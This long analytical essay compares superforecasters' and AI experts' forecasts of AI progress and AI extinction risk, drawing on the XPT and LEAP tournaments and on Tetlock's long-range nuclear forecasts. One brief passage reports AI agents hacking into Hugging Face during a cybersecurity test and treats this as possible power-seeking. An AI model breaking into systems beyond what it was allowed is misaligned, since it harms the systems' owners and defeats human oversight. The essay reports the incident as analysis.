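The question's wording makes this weaker evidence of distrust than it seems. If a researcher lowers his estimate from 20% to 10%, a sceptic at 0.1% has no obvious reason to move, however much she respects him, because his estimate is still a hundred times hers. Similarly, someone at 25% has little reason to become more worried when a superforecaster rises to 5%. A fairer test would have asked each camp how its forecasts would change if the other side's experts came to agree with it, or became even more certain that it was wrong.

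*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, divides the premises of an argument into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Under this scheme, the 2023 disagreement was mostly causal. The camps shared a definition of catastrophe, expected powerful AI this century and agreed that even a small risk of extinction was serious. They differed over what powerful AI would do and how people would respond to it. People form their priors about such things from a lifetime of examples, and they encounter hardly any new ones in a few weeks of discussion.

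### Cruxes that events have settled

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but one already has an answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible by then for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers was to decide the answer formally, but the solution clearly meets the question's wording.

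The sceptics had given this a 20% chance, and the concerned camp 10%. Neither camp expected it to change their estimates of risk much. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it did not, and the median sceptic at 0.12% and 0.10%. If the participants react as they predicted, one of the most striking achievements of AI so far will have left their disagreement almost unchanged.

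Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The question's list of such behaviour includes hacking without human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, as METR described in a report that August. This appears to meet the first half of the question, but the second half depends on whether OpenAI then tried to disable or destroy the system.

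The question about self-copying AI runs until the end of 2030. An evaluator could answer yes at any time before then but can't answer no until the deadline, and a no would do the most to narrow the disagreement between the camps.

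## Which group has been closer on AI progress so far?

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution settled only one question, and neither group expected to learn much about the risk from it. The tournament's short-range questions allow a broader comparison. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The experts were more accurate on AI, although both groups underestimated progress.

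### A tie over 38 questions

The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in its summary that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

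The experts in this comparison answered questions in their own fields, so their result combines AI specialists' forecasts about AI with climate specialists' forecasts about climate. Both the experts and the superforecasters beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Some of that gap may come from effort, since the participants had months to work on their forecasts and the public only answered a survey.

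The institute also tested two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The institute attributes this to the fact that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities, which kept to their trends.

A good forecaster can easily lose to a crude rule on questions like these. Suppose there are ten questions about ten independent disasters, each with a true chance of 3%. A forecaster who gives each a 3% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.0291, slightly better than the 0.03 expected from a rule that always assigns 0%. But there is a 74% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0009. Losing to the no-change rule over three fairly quiet years is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters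 lacked skill. Losing to the trend rule is stronger evidence, at least for quantities that move every year.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is the distance from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

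### The four AI results

The institute singles out four AI outcomes. Three are scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models), and one is a competition result.

- MATH contains problems from American high-school mathematics competitions.
- MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics.
- QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words, written so that a reader who only skims the passage will often get them wrong.
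- The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the best school-age mathematicians write proofs for six problems over two days. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. For the three benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the one AI achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
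|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four questions, but neither group did well. Results should land in the top half of a well-calibrated forecaster's range about half the time, and in the top tenth about one time in ten. Three of the four results landed in the top tenth of the superforecasters' range. All four landed in the top half of the experts' range, and the Olympiad result landed in their top tenth. Only the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY looks like a good forecast.

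Multiplying the four ratios is valid only if the outcomes are independent. If they were, the superforecasters would have given all four together a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500, so the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who began with even odds on which group understood AI better would end up 98.5% sure that it was the experts.

But the outcomes were not independent, because all four depended on how fast language models would improve. As a simplified case, suppose there are only two possible futures, a fast one in which all four results happen and a slow one in which none do. Suppose also that each group's probability for the fast future is its average from the table, 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts. If all four results happen, the evidence favours the experts by 24.6 to 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1. A fifth benchmark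 with the same cause would not change that ratio. The person who began with even odds would be 72% sure instead of 98.5%.

The right figure is between these extremes, probably much nearer to 2.5 than to 65. Reading a long passage and proving a theorem are different abilities, and a model could have gained one years before the other. But anyone in 2022 who underestimated the overall pace of AI progress was likely to get all four wrong.

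The way questions resolve also affects the Olympiad result. Forecasters predicted the year AI would win gold, so the question could resolve early only if AI won early. Other AI milestones in the tournament, such as an AI system having written three New York Times bestsellers, stay open until they happen or their deadlines pass, so the 38 resolved questions leave out any that happen later than forecasters expected. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates and do not have this problem.

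### Better knowledge or higher expectations?

On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The table gives the median forecasts and the results for 2024.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Climate experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

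Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off on each question. The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the actual figure, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate, where it was slow.

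This suggests that the experts may be ahead on AI because specialists generally expect too much of their own subject. People tend to choose a field because they think it matters, and they hear a lot about its successes. If specialists do have this bias, AI specialists would have looked good in these years whether or not they understood why AI was advancing. Counting results doesn't help much to test this idea, because the four on AI amount to little more than one piece of evidence and the two on climate may also share a cause.

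Forecasts of the cost of the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 also fit this explanation. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. The experts were closer, since Epoch's 2023 model already used $60 million as the current cost. But most of the experts in Hadshar's sample did not specialise in AI.

Other evidence suggests that knowledge helped. In mid-2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts of the MATH and MMLU scores a year ahead. Both results fell near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Someone who was merely enthusiastic about AI could have overshot. Steinhardt also thought that the machine-learning researchers in the XPT had done reasonably well on these benchmarks. But he is one person, and he had just seen other forecasters badly underestimate progress on both.

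People's expectations of AI also don't rise and fall together across different measures. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus that included a tournament with cash prizes. The forecasters there had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. A group that expected more of everything would have been more accurate than them on benchmarks and less accurate on the rest.

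The XPT's AI experts probably did know something useful about language models in 2022 that the superforecasters did not. But four related results cannot show how much of their lead came from this knowledge, especially since the climate experts also tended to expect more, and that made their forecasts worse.

### Forecasts from 2025 that events have overtaken

The institute has since collected many more forecasts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), its repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in LEAP's first three rounds, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Their forecasts extend to 2030 and 2040, but AI has already exceeded some of them.

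| Measure | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $105 billion by August 2026 |
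| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Experts: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | OpenAI published a computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 |

Several of these comparisons come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and he also scores his own forecasts, including the inaccurate ones.

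**FrontierMath**, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median member of the public expected AI to score 50% by 2030. Only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% by then, the level Murphy and colleagues count as saturation. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and later scored 94%, more than four years before the date by which experts expected 75%. The forecasts did not cover the benchmark's hardest problems, known as Tier 4. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier.

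Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, experts forecast AI scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the experts' figure for 2030 about five years early. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025.

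A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, luck matters a lot. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and several companies were trying. But if Todd's 53% comes from a set of the same size, it means eight problems were solved, which luck could hardly explain.

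**METR's time horizon** is the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The LEAP question used a success rate of 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's end-of-year forecast of 3 hours and was close to the other groups' forecasts.

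In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 was on track. METR reported in November that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate, so this figure is not directly comparable with the LEAP forecasts. METR also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, going from three hours to eight takes about five months. The median superforecaster had expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert not until 2030.

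**Revenue.** Annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may still have been too high.

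The groups gave similar forecasts on the Millennium Prize problems, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of DeepMind that a team there was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, or argued that current AI could apply known techniques but not invent new concepts. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems.

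Some of these forecasts were low partly because the institute's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. Many forecasters took this to make 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible. Todd, who gave a 7% chance by December 2027, attributes his own mistake to expecting a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and ones that need new insight. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

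### How far the newer forecasts favour the experts

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The XPT results support his ranking of experts above superforecasters. The LEAP results support it only weakly, because the two groups' forecasts were so similar and the superforecasters were more accurate on time horizons. LEAP mostly shows that both groups were still underestimating AI progress in 2025, as they had in 2022.

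Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because of how he read scores. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in half a year and keeps doubling at that pace, the next scores are 8%, 16% and 32%, though it is natural to expect 6% after 4%. He also did not know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

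The timing of his review also made underestimates easier to find. A record score cannot fall, so a forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. For example, Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. If that is far too optimistic, the error will not be clear for years. The misses in the table are too large for the timing to explain, but the timing does make a list of misses look more one-sided than the full set of forecasts may turn out to be.

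One apparent miss was due in large part to bad data. Todd says that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP had told its panellists that the share was about 2% in November 2024. The researchers who produced that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. So although the panellists' forecast was too low, they had, if anything, overestimated growth. They expected the share to double, but it grew by only about 40% from the revised midpoint.

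Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd agrees that there has been none.

Very high expectations could be wrong in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over all coding and then rapidly becoming superintelligent in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later update put it at about 75%. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

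### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The AI experts were both more accurate about AI and more worried about it, but short-range accuracy and worry were not clearly related across all XPT participants. The institute divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no consistent pattern in the groups' median estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

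The test could have missed a weak relationship between accuracy and beliefs about risk, because even with all 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would usually not reach significance. The accuracy scores also covered every subject, so a participant who forecast language models well could lose that advantage by forecasting hydrogen prices badly. A strong relationship would probably have shown up anyway. It is harder to say how much this should affect trust in either group's forecasts for 2100.

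Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar result in a different group of 421 forecasters, most of whom had some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as accurately as those who expected them later, who did slightly better, though the difference was not significant.

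As a group, these forecasters were good at predicting benchmarks, and their errors went both ways.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
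| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters had an easier task than the XPT's participants because they forecast only a year ahead, and some of them could see the results of a much stronger OpenAI model, o3, before they answered. Still, they followed AI closely and had very high expectations of it, yet they did not overestimate everything. This strengthens the case that the XPT's experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI partly because of what they knew. But the group was badly wrong about both revenue and public opinion, which suggests that such knowledge helps more in forecasting test scores than in forecasting their consequences.

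### The questions due in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. According to the institute's summary, they include:

- whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, and whether a system has met the four criteria for advanced AI;
- US spending on computer research and development, the share of US GDP from software and information services, and the share of people in the labour force across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries;
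- the rise in global surface temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and the share of electricity from the sun and wind;
- the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which both superforecasters and experts put at about two;
- whether anyone has used a nuclear weapon and caused significant casualties.

The questions about jobs and GDP cover AI's economic effects, which benchmark scores do not measure. The climate questions will show whether the experts were wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture technology or only expected progress too soon.

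The Bostrom question could give strong evidence only in the experts' favour. If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, the result will favour the experts, who gave this a 9% chance, over the superforecasters, who gave it 1%, by 9 to 1. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. Only five AI experts answered, so even a yes would be better evidence about those five people than about their field.

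When advanced AI arrives may be more informative. A system that met the four criteria by 2030 would surprise both groups, but it would surprise the superforecasters more, because they put the chance of one before 2035 at only 5%. The institute also plans to check whether the people who were accurate about 2024 and 2025 are still more accurate than the others in 2030, and whether those who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about extinction risk.

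## Does a good forecasting record carry over to distant questions?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters and domain experts tied overall on the questions that have resolved, so the tournament's results give no general reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100. Anyone who wants to defer to one group has to rely instead on the superforecasters' earlier record or the experts' knowledge of AI.

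### The case for each group

In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger makes the case for both superforecasters and domain experts. The case for superforecasters rests on their record of well-calibrated short-range forecasts, which isn't just luck. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes forecasting skill as a stable trait, meaning that people who have been accurate tend to remain so. But its data come from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, and the questions in one season are much more like those in the next than questions about elections are like questions about human extinction.

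Superforecasters also have practice with base rates. Tetlock advises forecasters to start with how often similar events have happened, then adjust for the details of the case. For AI, it is hard to decide which events are similar. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, but that record may be a poor guide to AI because no earlier technology could outthink people. One blog reader compared the task to predicting what would happen after an alien spaceship landed in a Vermont meadow. The forecast would depend on whether the aliens were friendly, which the forecaster would also have to predict.

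Another argument for trusting superforecasters is that they have no career in AI risk to protect. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) raise the general worry that specialists have professional reasons to exaggerate the importance of what they know. Experts on nuclear proliferation, for example, might be too ready to predict that nuclear weapons will spread.

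The argument for trusting the experts more is that AI may be changing too fast for outsiders to follow. Karger says that if only people at the frontier understand developments such as large language models and scaling laws, a forecasting record from "regular times" may not be much evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

Scott Alexander wondered whether anyone may disagree with the combined judgment of leading experts and the most accurate forecasters. But he also thought the superforecasters' arguments against AI risk were the same weak ones he had heard from other people, which made it harder for him to defer to their record. It is reasonable to trust forecasters less if they reason badly, but most people find opposing arguments weak, so this test tends to confirm whatever view one started with. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, noticed something similar in herself. She had expected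 to trust the superforecasters, but felt drawn to the experts once she saw that the superforecasters' numbers were lower than some of her own, and she was suspicious of the change.

Forecasters with good records also disagree with one another about AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus had both done very well in Alexander's yearly forecasting competition, and both put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample and that the forecasters' social circles might explain the difference. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives reasons to prefer the XPT's superforecasters, including that there were 88 of them and only 13 forecasters in the Samotsvety group.

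### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Researchers have little evidence about how accurate forecasts are over decades. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody still reliably measures the quantity it predicted.

Tetlock's study is a rare test of long-range forecasts. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he asked 34 forecasters the same question. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, but left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy.

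Forecasters counted as experts if they had worked or written on the subject. There were four nuclear experts in 1988, and 11 nuclear experts and nine border experts in 1997. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, for the forecasters and for two mechanical rules. One rule always predicted no change. The other assigned every country the average rate of change that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

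| Forecast | Experts | Non-experts | Average rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

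Forecasters could still beat both rules after 25 years, so long-range forecasting is not always hopeless. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. In their 25-year forecasts, nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

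The experts here did not show a professional tendency to exaggerate. When the nuclear experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. The border experts, if anything, underestimated how often borders would change.

Tetlock and colleagues think that a few questions might be enough to reproduce the nuclear experts' forecasts: whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it felt its existence was under threat, and whether reassurance or pressure could make it give up the programme. Those experts had learned what to look for from earlier cases. AI experts have no cases of extinction by AI to study, so their knowledge may help them less in forecasting extinction than in forecasting AI's results on the next benchmark.

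The study also offers some evidence that early accuracy lasts. The nuclear experts were slightly ahead at five years and still ahead at 25, while neither group led at any point on questions about borders. But there were few forecasters, they spent only about a minute on each country, and only three countries changed their nuclear status. None of the participants was a superforecaster, since Tetlock did not begin to identify them until 2011. The study compares specialists with well-educated generalists, so it can't show how people with proven short-range skill would have done.

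### The forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average answers:

| Period | Nuclear experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts' answers are consistent with each other. If the risk is 5% in each decade, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in a century is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, which matches their answer. The non-experts' 13% per decade would come to 75% over a century, far above their answer of 42%, so they either expected the world to become safer or underestimated how risk accumulates.

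The experts scored better than the non-experts over the first 25 years because they gave nuclear war a lower probability and none happened. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had an average Brier score of 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. We also can't infer from these scores how high the risk was. Even if it had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war.

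Low forecasts of AI extinction will likewise look accurate for as long as humanity survives. The groups' forecasts of nuclear war converge at 50 years, so even someone convinced that the experts were more skilled would learn almost nothing from their longer forecasts.

Forecasters' general outlook mattered more over longer periods. People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war, and this correlation strengthened from 0.55 for 10-year forecasts to 0.77 for 100-year forecasts. The increase is uncertain because the sample included only 34 people, but it would be expected if forecasters rely on their general outlook when they lack specific evidence.

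### Telling 0.1% from 3%

A forecaster can build an excellent record without being able to tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 3%. If the true chance of an event is 0.1% and she says 3%, her Brier score worsens on average by (0.03 − 0.001)², or about 0.0008. If she says 60% when the true chance is 70%, it worsens by 0.01, about 12 times as much. A record of Brier scores therefore mostly measures skill in the middle of the scale. Yet the mistake about the small risk is large when measured in odds. The odds at 3% are 31 times the odds at 0.1%, while the odds at 50% are only 19 times those at 5%.

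It also takes many questions to expose such a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives 3% to each of 100 independent events, and none of them happens. The chance of this is about 5% if the true probability of each event was 3%, and about 90% if it was 0.1%, so the result favours the lower figure by 19 to 1. It would take about 3,000 questions to get similarly strong evidence that a risk was practically zero rather than 0.1%, and there aren't that many questions about the end of the world.

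The scoring rule also affects how heavily a very low forecast is penalized if the event happens. Forecasts of 0.1% and 3% would then get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.998 and 0.941, but logarithmic penalties of 6.9 and 3.5. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because it gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss them too lightly.

There is some evidence that good forecasters can make fine distinctions among small probabilities. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, quoted by the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, said that forecasters in a study he co-wrote gained the most from precision when they described very small probabilities. But his example was the difference between 5% and 2%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction is well below both. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute says that people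 usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. This could have affected the tournament, which asked participants to think about extinction for months.

In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed letting forecasters practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. Karger has since described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how best to ask people about unlikely events. Researchers can test different ways of asking on risks whose size they already know, such as death by lightning or a falling fridge. These tests could show whether people can express a small risk accurately, but not whether they know how large the risk from AI is.

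### The people who best predicted others

The XPT used reciprocal scoring as a substitute for a long-range record, rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The table uses figures from Hadshar to compare each group's median with that of its best fifth.

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best fifth (16 people) | All AI experts | Best fifth (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
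| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Among the best predictors, the experts' extinction forecast is 2.7 times the superforecasters', compared with eight times for the full groups. The gap narrows because the best experts gave far lower forecasts than other experts. But the 0.24% forecast comes from only five people.

Hadshar thinks it plausible that people who predict others' opinions well are also more accurate in general. There is evidence of this link for short-range questions, but none for distant ones. The superforecasters' higher scores are weak evidence of better judgment, because the two groups predicted experts' opinions about equally well. The superforecasters' lead came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, whose opinions they may already have known.

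That doesn't explain why the less worried experts scored better than other experts. One possible reason is that people guess others' opinions partly from their own. An expert who privately thinks the risk is 20% might guess that the superforecasters' median is 5%, while one who thinks it is 0.3% might guess 0.4%. The second expert comes much closer, but only because she happens to agree with the superforecasters. Low guesses may also score better because they can't miss by as much. If the true median were 3%, a guess could be at most three percentage points too low but up to 97 too high, so a score based on squared errors in percentage points would penalise worried people more for projecting their views onto others.

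Karger and colleagues had proposed treating such measures as imperfect proxies and trusting them only where they proved useful, for instance by predicting outcomes. Nobody can yet compare forecasts for 2100 with outcomes, so the reciprocal scores are at most a mild reason to prefer the lower numbers.

### Are the other extinction forecasts too high?

Some critics think both groups' forecasts of extinction are far too high, and they cite the forecasts for nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, and nuclear experts put it at 0.55%. Toby Ord's estimate for nuclear war was 0.1%, but it also covers permanent disasters other than extinction. A commenter on the institute's announcement thought the forecasters had listed the right considerations about nuclear war but arrived at much too high a number.

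One critic's estimate of the yearly risk from nuclear war up to 2050 is about 600,000 times lower than the superforecasters' and seven million times lower than the nuclear experts'. The critic argues that if the forecasters are that far off about nuclear war, their forecasts about AI deserve little trust.

The objection is serious because nuclear war is the better understood danger, and because members of the public lowered their extinction estimates by a similar factor when the institute changed the question. But the critic's figure is also hard to defend. The superforecasters' forecast for 2050 works out at about 1 in 270,000 a year, so a figure 600,000 times lower is about 1 in 160 billion a year. Anyone defending that figure would have to be almost certain that they understood every way a nuclear war could lead to extinction, and the chance of a mistake in their reasoning is surely higher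 than 1 in 160 billion.

The objection also doesn't extend to natural causes of extinction. The superforecasters' 0.0043% by 2100 implies one such event about every 1.8 million years, which is believable for a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. For AI, the objection is a reason to suspect that both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are too high, though people could overestimate the risk from nuclear war and still underestimate the risk from AI. If both AI figures are too high by the same factor, the experts' figure is still about eight times the superforecasters'.

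### Combining the two forecasts

Someone who can't choose between the groups might average their forecasts, but there are several kinds of average. Two of them use odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.38% gives odds of 0.00381, and 3% gives odds of 0.03093.

| Method | Calculation | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.38% + 3%) ÷ 2 | 1.69% |
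| Arithmetic mean of odds | (0.00381 + 0.03093) ÷ 2, converted back | 1.71% |
| Geometric mean | √(0.38% × 3%) | 1.07% |
| Geometric mean of odds | √(0.00381 × 0.03093), converted back | 1.07% |

Using odds makes almost no difference at such low probabilities, but it does fix a flaw in the plain geometric mean. The plain mean gives a 1.07% chance of extinction and a 98.30% chance of avoiding it, which don't add up to 100%.

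The choice between arithmetic and geometric means matters more. The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one group is right and gives each an even chance of being that group. Someone 80% confident in the superforecasters would instead get 0.8 × 0.38% + 0.2 × 3%, or 0.9%. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the higher forecast. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038%, the equally weighted mean would fall only from 1.7% to 1.5%. The geometric mean would fall tenfold, from 1.1% to 0.11%, because it depends on the ratio between forecasts, and 0.38% is 100 times 0.0038%, just as 38% is 100 times 0.38%.

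The average depends even more on which forecasts go into it. The best reciprocal forecasters' 0.088% and 0.24% have an arithmetic mean of 0.16% and a geometric mean of 0.15%. The medians that Karger gives for the start of the tournament, 0.5% and 6%, have an arithmetic mean of 3.25% and a geometric mean of 1.7%.

Averaging works best when forecasters have similar information and make different mistakes, which partly cancel. If they have different information, the right answer can lie outside the range of their forecasts. Suppose two doctors start from a 10% chance that a patient has a disease, and each notices a different symptom that doubles the odds. Each doctor says 18%, but the two symptoms together raise the probability to 31%. Tetlock and colleagues compared simple averaging with a Bayesian method that allows for differences in information. The Bayesian method was more accurate over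 5 and 10 years, but averaging was slightly better over 25, perhaps because the forecasters' specialised information no longer helped that far ahead.

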